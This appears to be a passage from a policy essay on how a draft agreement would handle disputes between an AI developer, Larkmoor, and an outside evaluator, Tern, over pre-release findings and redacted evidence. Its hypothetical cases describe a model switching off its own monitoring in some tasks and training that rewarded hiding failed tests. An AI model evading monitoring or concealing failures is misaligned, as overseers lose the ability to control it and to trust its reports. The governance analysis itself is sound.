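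On Monday, a week before Larkmoor is due to release its new model, Tern reports that the model switched off its own monitoring in 4 of 2,000 long programming tasks. On Tuesday, Larkmoor replies that a broken tool misled the model in two of the four. Tern disagrees, and the arbiter has until Thursday to read the logs. The arbiter finds that Larkmoor is right about the tool. Tern corrects its report but maintains that the other two tasks show a serious danger, because customers will run far more than 2,000 tasks.

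On Friday the directors hear from Tern and from Larkmoor's managers. The directors may postpone the release, or go ahead and publish their reasons. The agreement gives Tern no veto. A developer would be unlikely to accept one based on evidence this open to dispute. But the managers can't release the model until the directors know about the finding, and customers can read about it on the day of release.

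Clause 7 of the draft covers only the model's release, but Larkmoor's engineers may have been using the model for weeks. A better version would also require the directors to decide at the same meeting whether internal use can continue.

**Redaction of the key evidence.** Tern concludes that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Its main evidence is the rule that scored the model's answers, and Larkmoor marks the whole passage about that rule as a trade secret. The arbiter decides that Larkmoor can keep the exact formula secret, but Tern may say the rule gave full marks to answers that left out failed tests. Tern publishes that sentence, discloses that its conclusion also depends on the formula, and sends the full report to the EU's AI Office.

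The case is harder if even a short description would reveal the method. The arbiter would then uphold the whole redaction, leaving readers with a serious accusation and no evidence, much as parts of METR's November assessment did. Under clause 5, a second evaluator would read the passage and say whether it supports Tern's conclusion. Larkmoor would probably resist this clause more than any other, because one more organisation would learn the secret.
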